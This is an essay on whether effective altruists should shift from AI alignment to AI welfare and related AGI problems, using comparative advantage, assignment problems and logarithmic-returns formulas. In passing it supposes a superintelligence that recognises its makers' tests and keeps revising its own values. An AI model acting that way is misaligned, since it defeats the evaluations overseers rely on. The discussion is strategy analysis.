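# Comparative and absolute advantage in choosing an altruistic movement's focus

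## The two kinds of advantage and the choice facing effective altruism

Comparative advantage is an idea from the economics of trade about how people, firms or countries should divide work when some of them are better than others at most things. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with given time and money and to act on the answer, has borrowed the idea for choosing careers and causes. The movement now faces a choice about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a human expert. Many people who work on alignment, the research meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, came to it through EA. In October 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that the movement put more of its people on other problems that AGI will raise.

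A group can be better than everyone else at alignment work and still do more good by working on something else. This is because the group's decision depends on how its own options compare with each other, rather than on how its ability compares with other people's.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

The standard example comes from David Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo supposed that in England a certain large quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to produce, and a certain large quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal the same quantity of cloth takes 90 men a year, and the same quantity of wine takes 80. Historians of economics still argue about what Ricardo meant the four numbers to show, and what follows is the textbook reading.

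| | Men for a unit of cloth | Men for a unit of wine | Cost of a unit of wine, in cloth | Cost of a unit of cloth, in wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

Absolute advantage means producing more of something than another party does with the same time or resources. Portugal has an absolute advantage over England in both wine and cloth, but Ricardo concluded that Portugal should still buy its cloth from England. Although England needs 100 men to make the cloth and Portugal needs only 90, those 90 Portuguese will get more cloth by making wine and selling it.

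The reason is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. The 120 men who make a unit of wine in England could have made 120/100 = 1.2 units of cloth instead, while the 80 winemakers in Portugal could have made 80/90, or about 0.89 units. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth for each unit of wine. England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth, about 0.83 units compared with 1.13 in Portugal. A party has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of the other good than its counterpart does to produce a unit, so England has one in cloth and Portugal has one in wine. Each country's opportunity cost of cloth is the reciprocal of its opportunity cost of wine, so no country can have a comparative advantage in both goods, however productive it is. Even a country that is worse at producing both has a comparative advantage in one of them, unless the two countries'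 ratios are equal.

If each country makes one unit of each good for itself, they need 220 + 170 = 390 men in total. If England makes both units of cloth and Portugal both units of wine, they get the same goods with 200 + 160 = 360 men. Any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine leaves both better off. If they trade one for one, England gets its wine for the labour of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the labour of 80 men instead of 90.

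A commenter on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an EA Forum post about hiring, quotes a two-person example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, while his neighbor Kaitlyn needs four. James could instead earn $30,000 filming a commercial in his two hours, and Kaitlyn could earn $50 at McDonald's in her four. James should therefore leave the lawn to Kaitlyn, even though he mows faster. The commenter then supposes that James is the best lawn-mower in the world and that other celebrities earn at least as much from commercials as he does. He should still film the commercial, because mowing would cost him $30,000 regardless of how he ranks among mowers.

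The same reasoning solves the puzzle in principle if alignment research takes the place of the lawn and a problem that hardly anyone works on takes the place of the commercial. In practice, there are no prices for comparing the two. James knows his fee, and England and Portugal can negotiate a price, but nobody quotes a price for a year of research on the moral status of AI systems.

The hiring post criticises job candidates who consider the supply of labour but ignore the demand for it. Its example is a candidate who believes they are the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure proprietary database, and concludes that their comparative advantage is to stay there because no EA organisation needs that work. But an EA organisation may need a mediocre graphic designer more than anyone needs the world's best optimiser of that database. The post also contends that the theory of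 comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them, because an applicant seldom knows who else is in the pool. That seems fair as advice to job applicants. A movement deciding where to send hundreds of people can learn more about the pool than one applicant can, but it still has to estimate what each kind of work is worth, and adjusting that estimate for everyone else's choices requires a separate calculation.

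*Comparative advantage*, a glossary entry from Effective Altruism Concepts, adds two cautions. The first is that comparative advantage depends on the comparison group. A talented programmer with some management skill has a comparative advantage in programming against most of the world, and possibly in management against the other programmers at her firm. So a claim that effective altruists have a comparative advantage in AI welfare needs to specify over whom. The second is that everyone could simply follow their comparative advantage if the market for doing good were perfectly efficient, but it isn't, and some areas are so neglected that they deserve work even from people who have less of an advantage there.

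### Effective altruism and its test for a cause

Harris (2026) notes in *EA, AI, and the End of Work* that MacAskill helped to launch effective altruism and cofounded the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the pledge organisation Giving What We Can. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, who interviewed MacAskill, called the idea trivially true but also ambitious and controversial. Few people object to doing good effectively, but controversy starts when the movement ranks causes and places some admirable ones low. The movement's long-standing causes are global health, animal welfare, pandemics and the risks of AI.

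Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its importance (how much good solving the problem would do), its neglectedness (how little work it receives relative to its size) and its tractability (how far extra effort would go). Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the most useful tasks, so each additional person adds less. These criteria don't depend on who does the work, so a movement of lawyers and a movement of mathematicians would rank causes the same way, and both would still have to ask what they are good at.

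Three problems recur in the argument about AGI. Alignment work is the technical core of AI safety. AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and, if so, what people owe them. Space governance is the rules on who may use, own or settle places and resources beyond Earth.

### MacAskill's proposal

MacAskill made his proposal in a post titled "Effective altruism in the age of AGI" and discussed it again in an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026. He started from two developments. AI systems from GPT-4 onwards had begun to reason in impressively human-like ways, sooner than most people expected, and EA had suffered serious setbacks. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom the public strongly associated with the movement, had committed enormous crimes. New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise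 a tenth of their income, fell from 1,600 in 2022 to 600 in 2023.

MacAskill rejects two reactions to this. One is to let EA fade. On this view, EA is what he calls a "legacy project", useful for getting people to take AI seriously before the rest of the world did, and anyone who still cares should now just work on AI safety. Some of the movement's institutions had already shifted towards AI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would do less general community building around EA, though it added that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. The other reaction is to return to the classic causes, chiefly global health and animal welfare, and leave AI to the specialists.

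The premise that EA is dying looks weak given MacAskill's figures. He reports about 20% yearly growth on the Centre for Effective Altruism's main measures and estimates that money moved to effective charities rose from $1.2 or $1.3 billion to around $1.8 billion in the latest year. The final figures were not in when he spoke, and as a founder of the movement he is hardly a neutral judge of its health. Growth also doesn't determine what the movement's purpose is.

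His third way is for EA to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. It would keep its older causes, AI safety included, and add a longer list:

- AI welfare;
- AI character, meaning the personality and dispositions that developers give their models;
- AI persuasion and the damage AI could do to public reasoning;
- the concentration of power in a few human hands;
- space governance.

He even put rough target percentages on how the movement's people should spread across all this.

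The list predates the post. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the possibility that AI will automate research and compress a century of technological change into about a decade. It describes the problems this would bring as "grand challenges". The first it discusses is AI takeover, followed by highly destructive technologies, ways of concentrating power, ways of locking in one set of values, AI agents and digital minds, and space governance. It then covers new competitive pressures, disruption to how people form beliefs, the problem of using abundance well, and unknown unknowns. Alignment bears mainly on AI takeover.

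One argument for putting alignment first, and perhaps working on nothing else, is that if researchers solve it, people can ask an aligned superintelligence to deal with the other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* agrees that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these challenges. But some will arrive before it does, and some solutions work only if people put them in place in advance. The clearest case is an agreement to share power after AGI, because the parties have much less reason to sign once one of them has won. This is a good argument for starting early on certain problems but not on the whole list, so anyone who wants to add a cause to the movement's portfolio has to show that it can't wait.

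MacAskill gives three reasons for thinking EA should be the movement to do this. The first is that the additional problems are important and hardly anyone works on them. His best example is AI character. A few people at a few companies decide how these systems behave, mostly by reacting to whatever has just gone wrong, and he thinks people have given very little thought to how AI characters will act in large groups over long periods. Forethought, the research organisation where he works, has published a similar list of neglected projects, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, and itself works on AI character evaluation and space governance. People who work on a problem tend to know how few others do, but they also tend to think the problem matters, so their claims about neglect are more reliable than their claims about importance.

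His second reason is that these problems suit a particular mindset. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he asks for people who are nerdy, careful and ethically serious, who care more about finding the truth than defending a side, and who can entertain very strange ideas without falling in love with them. He finds AI rights and wellbeing the most obvious case. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why anyone would tie such work to a brand that now evokes FTX and, for some, shrimp welfare. MacAskill answered that he isn't attached to the words "effective altruism" and is defending a way of thinking. This makes his proposal more appealing but also harder to test, because a group defined by how people think has no membership list to count.

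The third reason came from readers of a draft in which MacAskill had written mainly about problems other than alignment. Some of them objected that the EA mindset is just as important in AI safety, and he accepted this as a further point in EA's favour.

### Three claims that people run together

The recommendation to move people out of alignment work depends on three claims: that the new problems are neglected, that they suit effective altruists especially well, and that ordinary incentives already draw people into alignment work. Each claim could be true even if the others are false.

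Neglect is a feature of the problem, so if hardly anyone works on AI welfare, anybody has a reason to consider it, whether or not they are an effective altruist. MacAskill expects AI rights and wellbeing to be mainstream concerns within about five years. If he is right, this part of the case for moving to AI welfare will weaken as more people start working on it.

Showing that a group of people is suited to a problem is harder than it seems. Wiblin introduced the post as an account of the EA mindset's comparative advantage, and the summary Wiblin published with the interview matches that mindset to the neglected problems around superintelligence. But a good match shows at most an absolute advantage at those problems. To establish a comparative advantage, we also need to know how much better effective altruists are than other people at alignment. A list of attractive character traits is not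 much evidence that they have even an absolute advantage on the neglected problems.

The claim about incentives is about what happens to alignment after someone leaves it. Alignment researchers can earn a salary at an AI company, and people don't need an unusual philosophy to want to enter the field. As Wiblin pointed out in the interview, a person may want everyone to survive and their own children to inherit a better world. Fewer people will work on the welfare of AI systems for reasons like these. If someone equally good replaces an effective altruist who leaves, alignment loses little, even if the person who left has no talent for the new problem. Without a replacement, the loss could be large, however neglected the new problem is and however well it suits the person.

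AI companies now pay for alignment research, but it doesn't follow that effective altruists have a comparative advantage in AI welfare. Comparative advantage depends on relative skill, while the companies' funding affects how crowded alignment research is and who would replace someone who left it.

Relative skill matters a good deal to MacAskill's third reason, because it counts against the move. To use invented figures, a researcher with the EA mindset might do one and a half times as much AI welfare work in a year as the person who would otherwise do it, and twice as much alignment work. Like Portugal, that researcher is better at both, with a comparative advantage in alignment. Moving to AI welfare could still do more good if neglect makes the work there valuable enough, but the case for moving would then rest on neglect, despite the researcher's comparative advantage.

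The draft's critics also specified where in AI safety the mindset is valuable. Much alignment research deals with today's models, such as training them on human ratings of their answers. The harder problem is to align a superintelligence that may recognise every test its makers set and may go on revising its own values. Some researchers told MacAskill that colleagues who think about that larger picture contribute much more than those who treat safety as a job. This is hearsay, and he gives no numbers. If it is correct, though, how much is lost by moving someone depends on which part of alignment they leave. Someone who tunes current models may be easy to spare, but someone who works on the superintelligence problem has much the same rare habits of mind that MacAskill wants for AI welfare and is already using them on work few others can do.

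## How to compare two problems when other people also work on them

How much good a person does by changing jobs depends on what other people are already doing and how they react. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, a set of research notes published by 80,000 Hours in 2018, starts with the smallest case, in which two people choose between two jobs and their output is measured in units of impact.

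| | Research | Outreach | Loss from doing research instead of outreach | Outreach given up per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If a second worker in either job is as useful as the first, both should go into outreach, for a total of 11. Carlie doesn't need to know anything about Dave to work this out.

Now suppose each job has room for only one person, so a second person would add nothing. This is an extreme case of diminishing returns, and it means Carlie and Dave should take different jobs. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8 units. If they swap, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though Carlie is better at it and he would do four times as much good in outreach if that job were open to him.

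80,000 Hours concludes that Dave has a comparative advantage in research, because it defines comparative advantage as the job in which a person has the most impact once people can coordinate. By the economists' definition, his comparative advantage is in outreach, because he gives up 4 units of outreach for each unit of research and Carlie gives up only 3.5. 80,000 Hours also describes Dave as relatively less bad at research than Carlie, which looks like a slip, since by its own figures he is 50% as productive as she is in research and 57% in outreach. He still belongs in research, because putting him there lowers total impact by 3 units, while putting Carlie there would lower it by 5.

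### Why the ratio can give the wrong answer

In Ricardo's model, a country can divide its labour as finely as it likes. If it is slow at making cloth, it can put more workers on it, so what matters is how much wine it gives up for each extra unit of cloth. But here only one person can hold each job. If Dave takes the research job and produces little, we can't add more of his labour to make up for it, so we have to compare the total output under the two ways of filling the jobs.

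Economists call this the assignment problem, and Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann analysed it in 1957. If a₁₂ stands for what the first person produces in the second job, and so on, the first person should take the first job when

a₁₁ + a₂₂ > a₁₂ + a₂₁, or equivalently a₁₁ − a₁₂ > a₂₁ − a₂₂.

The second version compares differences rather than ratios. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"*, gives an example where comparing ratios gives the wrong assignment. One worker produces 1 unit at the first firm and 9 at the second. Another produces 2 and 11. The ratios are 9 to 1 and 5.5 to 1, so the weaker worker has the comparative advantage at the second firm. But sending that worker there yields 9 + 2 = 11, while sending the stronger one yields 11 + 1 = 12. If the second firm could hire both, they would produce 20 and the problem would disappear.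 Heckman concludes that opportunity cost governs the assignment, rather than absolute or comparative advantage. Here, opportunity cost is the output given up by moving a whole person.

Ratios become the right test again when the two kinds of work multiply each other's value, which economists call complementarity. A well-run event and its advertising, for example, are each worth little without the other. In its appendix, 80,000 Hours assumes that total value equals research times outreach and finds that Dave should still do research, since 1 × 7 = 7 beats 2 × 3 = 6. This result depends on a change that 80,000 Hours doesn't comment on. Dave's outreach is 3 here, but it was 4 in the main example. With the original 4, having Carlie do research and Dave do outreach gives 2 × 4 = 8, which beats 7 and is the same assignment as the textbook ratio gives.

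The ratio also works when each role takes many people. In another of 80,000 Hours' examples, 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave can either do direct work or earn money to pay for it, and each direct worker costs $2. A Carlie produces 3 units of direct work or earns $4. A Dave produces 1 unit or earns $2. If all the Daves earn, their $60 pays for the 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who produce 60 units. A Carlie gives up $1.33 for each unit of direct work and a Dave gives up $2, so using the ratio correctly puts the Carlies in direct work and the Daves in earning here. Ratios are more useful to a movement placing hundreds of people than to two people choosing between the same two jobs.

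Increasing returns overturn the original answer. Suppose value equals the square of total research plus the square of total outreach, and Dave's outreach is again 3. The better way of splitting up then gives 7² + 1² = 50, while both doing outreach gives (7 + 3)² = 100. Dave should join Carlie, since each makes the other's work more valuable. A field with three researchers may well have increasing returns, because a fourth can check the others' work. The usual argument for working on neglected problems depends on the opposite assumption, that the first few people are the most useful.

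### Whether anyone reacts

Two of the three conditions that 80,000 Hours says make coordination important are that returns diminish or roles complement each other, and that a community's skills don't match its needs. For example, if a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, and half its members are good at each, everyone can do what they are good at. But if 70% are better at research, some of them may have to run operations.

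The remaining condition is responsiveness, which is how much other people change what they do in response to one's own choice. Suppose Dave will do outreach no matter what Carlie does. If each job has only one seat, her outreach adds nothing and her research adds 2 units, so she should do research. Together they produce 6 units instead of 8, and Carlie can't fix that alone. 80,000 Hours thinks responsiveness depends on whether people hear what a community needs, are willing to act on it, and agree about what is valuable.

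Sometimes all these conditions hold. Todd (2017) recounts in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* that he and a colleague, Matt, both considered working at 80,000 Hours in its early days. Matt could earn much more, and the two judged Todd the better person to run the organisation. Todd ran it, and Matt took a well-paid job and became one of its largest early donors. Their circumstances were close to ideal because they knew each other, wanted the same thing and could share information.

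The comparison gets harder when people disagree about which cause matters most. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* imagines Allison, who cares most about animals but has a doctorate in machine learning, and Bettina, who cares most about AI but has a background in economics and farm-animal activism. If each works on the other's preferred cause, both causes get a better-suited worker. According to the post, people mostly don't make such swaps. Someone who takes the less appealing cause has to trust a stranger to do the same, and has to stay motivated for years. One commenter reported working on biological risks because of his comparative advantage, even though he thought AI was the bigger problem. He also thought such swaps were easier between neighbouring causes than between, say, AI and animal welfare.

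Another commenter on the same post pointed out that the comparison group changes over time. Somebody may move into operations because the movement is short of managers, but better managers may join a few years later, when it is hard to return to research. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about checking whether a shortage will last. So even in a movement whose members want to coordinate, people respond to each other's choices only partially and slowly.

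### A movement member and an outsider

The movement's choice about AGI involves people who have not promised to coordinate with it. Suppose a member of the movement produces 6 units in alignment or 4 in AI welfare, and an outsider produces 5 in alignment or 1 in AI welfare.

If each field has one seat, the member should take the one in AI welfare. The member then produces 4 units there and the outsider produces 5 in alignment, for a total of 9. If they swapped, the total would be 6 + 1 = 7. The member is better than the outsider at both, but gives up 2 units by moving to AI welfare, while the outsider would give up 4. The member also gives up less alignment per unit of AI welfare, 1.5 units compared with the outsider's 5. So the member has a comparative advantage in AI welfare whether it is defined by differences or by ratios.

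Suppose instead that the outsider stays in alignment regardless, and that a second alignment researcher is as useful as the first. Then the member should stay too, because 6 + 5 = 11 is more than 4 + 5 = 9. The member still has a comparative advantage in AI welfare, but it is no longer a reason to go there. If alignment has room for only one researcher and the outsider already fills that position, the member adds nothing by staying and 4 by moving to AI welfare. So when the outsider won't move, the member's best choice depends on how quickly returns diminish.

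This step is necessary because, as 80,000 Hours notes, people trying to do good can't rely on prices as traders do. If Portugal stops making cloth, cloth becomes more expensive there, and an English weaver can profit by selling some without knowing how many men Portugal uses to make wine or caring about the welfare of the Portuguese. But when altruists keep working on alignment, AI welfare doesn't become more profitable, so an AI company has no new reason to take it up. The company may do so for reasons of its own, but it would have had those reasons anyway.

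Departures from alignment work more like a market, because a company has a reason to look for a replacement when an altruist leaves a salaried alignment post. Outsiders may therefore respond when the movement leaves alignment but not when it stays, so a calculation has to treat the two cases separately.

### The value of one more person

80,000 Hours suspects that comparative advantage matters less in large populations, because adding one person hardly changes the value of adding the next. This reasoning applies more to a field with hundreds of workers than to a job with one opening. If everyone else's choices are fixed, the movement can compare the marginal value of each field, meaning the good one more person would do there given the work already under way.

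This requires some assumption about how value grows with labour. The usual one is logarithmic: each doubling of the labour in a field adds the same amount of value. If L is the labour already in the field, counted in ordinary workers, and w is a weight for how much progress there is worth, then

value = w × ln L.

The slope of this curve is w / L. A newcomer who does the work of a ordinary workers therefore adds approximately

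w × a / L.

Doubling the field is worth about 0.69 × w whatever the field's size, so one way to guess w is to ask what a doubling would achieve. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an EA Forum post, uses the same curve with money in place of labour, and its weight combines a cause's importance with its tractability. Neglectedness, the third of effective altruism's usual criteria, enters as 1 / L. None of the three criteria covers a, which describes the person rather than the problem. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the criteria around 2013, and 80,000 Hours adopted a quantitative version from late 2014.

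In another invented example, an ordinary outsider has a productivity of 1 in either field. A member of the movement has a productivity of 3 in alignment and 1 in AI welfare.

| | Weight w | Member's productivity a | Existing labour L | Value of one more member, w × a / L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 | 3 | 1,500 | 0.02 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 | 50 | 0.04 |

The member has an absolute advantage over the outsider in alignment but not in AI welfare, so the member's comparative advantage is also in alignment. Yet one more member does twice as much good in AI welfare. Alignment is ahead by a factor of 5 on weight and 3 on productivity, or 15 in total, but it already has 30 times the labour. The argument for moving the member to AI welfare therefore rests entirely on its neglect, not on the member's talent for it.

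Comparative advantage would still matter if the movement could also choose where outsiders work. An outsider adds 10 × 1 / 1,500, or about 0.007, in alignment and 0.04 in AI welfare. Moving an outsider from alignment to AI welfare therefore gains about 0.033, while moving a member gains only 0.02. The best plan would follow comparative advantage, keeping members in alignment and sending outsiders to AI welfare. But the movement can only move its own members, and with these numbers they do more good in AI welfare.

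AI welfare matches alignment when 2 × 1 / L = 0.02, which happens when AI welfare has 100 workers. A member should move to AI welfare if it has fewer workers than that, and stay in alignment otherwise. The two problems also tie if the member is worth six outsiders in alignment instead of three, or if alignment's weight is 20 instead of 10.

MacAskill makes a claim of this kind in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, arguing that people entering the neglected areas are generally more valuable to the movement than additional people in technical safety or safety governance. He thinks the AGI-related problems outside alignment and biological risk are together at least as big a deal as those two, which would give the new areas a large combined weight. He also accepts that the EA mindset is valuable in safety work, which raises *a* in alignment and counts against the move. He doesn't quantify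 either consideration, so a reader can't tell which outweighs the other. He concedes that his case may look very weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover very likely. In the formula, that person has a larger *w* for alignment and should stay there if it is large enough.

### When someone else takes the empty seat

The table assumes that a member who leaves alignment leaves a gap. If an outsider of productivity 1 takes the post, and would otherwise have done nothing useful, alignment loses only the difference between them:

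10 × (3 − 1) / 1,500 ≈ 0.013.

Moving to AI welfare is now worth three times as much as staying, and the break-even point rises from 100 welfare workers to 150.

People in effective altruism once applied this reasoning too freely. They argued that if Amy turns down a job at a good charity, Bob will take it, so she adds only the difference between her work and his. Todd apologised in his talk for 80,000 Hours' part in spreading this argument, which he called the simple analysis of replaceability. There may be no Bob to take the job. Charities told 80,000 Hours that they had been trying to fill some positions for some time, and donors were often ready to fund anyone good enough, so when a suitable person didn't apply, the position stayed empty. Todd was talking about charities in 2017, and a well-paid job at an AI company may attract more candidates, but an employer's willingness to pay doesn't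 guarantee that anyone suitable will apply.

Todd's other objection is that Bob would have been doing something else. If Amy takes the job, Bob is free for a second job, which may free someone else for a third, until the chain reaches a post that would have stayed empty. The same chain runs in reverse when someone leaves. How much it matters depends on where the replacement comes from, as the invented figures show:

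| What happens to the alignment post | Loss in alignment | Loss elsewhere | Net effect of moving one member to AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays empty | 0.020 | 0 | +0.020 |
| An outsider of productivity 1 with no useful alternative takes it | 0.013 | 0 | +0.027 |
| An outsider of productivity 3 with no useful alternative takes it | 0 | 0 | +0.040 |
| An outsider of productivity 1 leaves AI welfare to take it | 0.013 | 0.040 | −0.013 |

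In the last row, the two people swap jobs, which leaves AI welfare as productive as before and alignment with a less productive worker. A full swap is unlikely, but less extreme versions are plausible. A replacement may come from security research or another alignment team, and the comparison should include the loss to the work they leave.

The same test applies to the field the member joins, where it is easier to forget. If an AI welfare organisation has one salaried post and would have given it to someone else of productivity 1, the member who gets it adds 2 × (1 − 1) / 50 = 0, at least until the unsuccessful candidate finds something else useful to do. MacAskill warns that the neglected areas don't yet have many organisations or fellowships to take people in. Having few posts makes a field look neglected in the formula, but it also makes a newcomer more likely to displace somebody. The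 figure of 0.04 applies only to a member who adds to the total work done, perhaps by starting a project that nobody else would have started.

80,000 Hours suggests asking a hiring manager how valuable the applicant would be, how valuable the other candidates would be, and what those candidates would do if they didn't get the job. These are the right questions, though the manager can probably give only a vague answer to the last.

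### What the logarithm assumes

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the main defence of logarithmic returns. A field contains many separate problems that vary enormously in difficulty, and people tend to work on the easier and more valuable ones first. Under some assumptions about how difficulty and benefits vary, each doubling of resources then produces about the same amount of progress, so if resources grow exponentially, progress should be roughly linear in time. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed it too, although Cotton-Barratt grants that the using up of good opportunities may not be the whole reason.

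A related argument applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose the number of person-years needed to solve it is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 as between 1,000 and 2,000. Each doubling of effort then has about the same chance of reaching the solution. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* builds on this argument. A commenter there describes logarithmic returns as essentially "an ignorance prior", and it seems right to assume them only until one knows more about the problem.

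Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start and very end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well such counts measure progress. If the finding holds, the rule fits neglected problems poorly, because nearly all of them are young.

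Replacing the logarithm with a square root in both fields, but keeping the weights, reverses the result. The slope of w × √L is w / (2√L), so a member adds 10 × 3 / (2√1,500) ≈ 0.39 in alignment and 2 × 1 / (2√50) ≈ 0.14 in AI welfare. Returns to labour still diminish, but too slowly for AI welfare's neglect to outweigh alignment's other advantages.

That reversal is partly an artefact of keeping the same weights when the curve changes. On the logarithmic curve, the weight of 10 describes the value of a proportional increase in alignment work at any field size. On the square-root curve, a 1% increase is worth more in a larger field, so the same weight implies a much higher value when the field is large. It is better to estimate what 1% more labour would achieve in each field today and set w to 100 times that. Then w × a / L is approximately right for any smooth curve, because it depends only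 on the slope at the field's present size.

The choice of curve still affects how long the advantage lasts as people arrive. If AI welfare starts at 0.04 with 50 workers and alignment stays at 0.02, the break-even point is 100 workers with logarithmic returns and 200 with square-root returns. Economists often use a family of curves in which marginal value is proportional to L raised to the power −η, with η = 1 for the logarithm and η = 0.5 for the square root. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which by default treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic, modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with η = 0.375. That value would put the break-even point at about 320 workers. GiveWell's charities are a poor guide to research on AI welfare, but the range of results shows how uncertain a movement's target size for a young field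 is.

Returns in a young field may also increase at first. A commenter on the tractability post gave the example of a COVID vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease appeared. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have solved the problem. Another commenter investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause but gave up on it because there were no organisations to fund. Dividing by a very small L gives such fields enormous scores. Those scores may be right if early work attracts later workers, but then the value comes from the later workers, so someone has to estimate whether they will join.

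### What the weights hide

Someone has to guess the weights, and w and L may not be independent. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a case where other people are well informed and share one's values. They will already have moved from worse causes to better ones until the marginal values are equal, so a nearly empty field is probably empty because it is unpromising, and its neglect is no reason to enter it. The post suggests looking for causes that others avoid for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do, for example because they don't share one's values.

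AI welfare partly fits this pattern. A company has little commercial reason to care whether its models have interests, and most people have never considered the question. But others may avoid the problem because they doubt that AI systems can have experiences, or that anyone could find out whether they do. Those doubts are reasons to lower w, and a movement that looks only at how few people work on the problem will miss them.

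The largest risk is that the estimate merely repeats what the person making it already believed. *ITN 201*, an August 2025 post about such back-of-the-envelope estimates, calls this "conclusion-laundering". It considers them reliable for narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes, but much less so for broad or speculative ones. In the invented example, few people could defend weighting alignment ten times as much as AI welfare rather than five times, but the two fields tie at ten and AI welfare is twice as good at five.

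*ITN 201* also points out that it is easy to get L wrong by defining a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting its workers. Suppose the weight of 2 for AI welfare includes the value of learning which systems are conscious, but the 50 workers include only people with AI welfare in their job titles. If 100 consciousness scientists are doing equally relevant work, L is 150 and a new member adds about 0.013, less than the 0.02 in alignment. Alignment's 1,500 could be too low for the same reason, if it leaves out engineers who make models more reliable without calling their work safety.

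As a check, the post suggests setting the formula aside and outlining what additional people would accomplish. For AI welfare, that means naming the project the fifty-first researcher would take on and comparing it with what the same person would have finished in alignment that year.

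## What happens to alignment work once companies, governments and universities pay for it

The hypothetical comparison above assumed 1,500 alignment workers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that there are about 600, twice McAleese's estimate for 2022. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the number of workers halves what one more person adds. An altruist deciding whether to leave alignment still needs to know how reliable the estimate is, whether alignment has become more important since 2022, and whether the newcomers do the same work the altruist would do.

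### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese measured staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. He listed 67 active technical organisations, which do alignment research, security work and model testing, and 49 active non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy.

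| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Both | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

His own growth rates are lower, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, because he fitted curves to all the years since 2010 instead of comparing two counts.

The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is hard to believe. Based on the founding dates in his table, organisations that already existed in 2022 employ about 290 of the 500. If only 100 people worked on these problems in 2022, those organisations must have nearly tripled in size. Some surely grew, but the 2022 estimate probably also missed some. The technical doubling is more plausible, since organisations founded in 2023 or later employ about 240 people, which accounts for most of the increase of 300.

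Commenters on the post found both undercounting and overcounting. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who do the same research under another name, as well as many Chinese groups. The table also lists 10 technical FTEs at the commenter's own centre, which has about 18 by his estimate. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the number doing the research. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there work on the risks of transformative AI. For technical work, the undercounting looks larger than the overcounting, so 600 is probably too low.

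There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, but newer figures for some of the largest employers change our understanding of who pays for alignment work.

### Who pays for it

Grouping McAleese's technical list by employer gives this breakdown:

| Employer | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 15% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
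| University groups | about 130 | 22% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes | about 330 | 55% |

If these figures are right, the companies that build the most capable models employ only about one in seven technical safety researchers, so it would be an exaggeration to say that industry has taken over alignment work.

The company figures are probably the weakest in the table, though. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15 six months earlier. Hiring can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so Olson and McAleese must have meant different things by safety work. Olson's total also lacks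 a clear definition, according to the summary.

Replacing McAleese's figures for these companies with Olson's raises the technical total to about 890 and the developers' share to 42%. Olson's main complaint is that safety staff make up only 3.4% of the companies' workforce. That is a fair criticism of the companies' priorities, but the marginal-value formula depends on how many people work on the problem, not on their share of the workforce.

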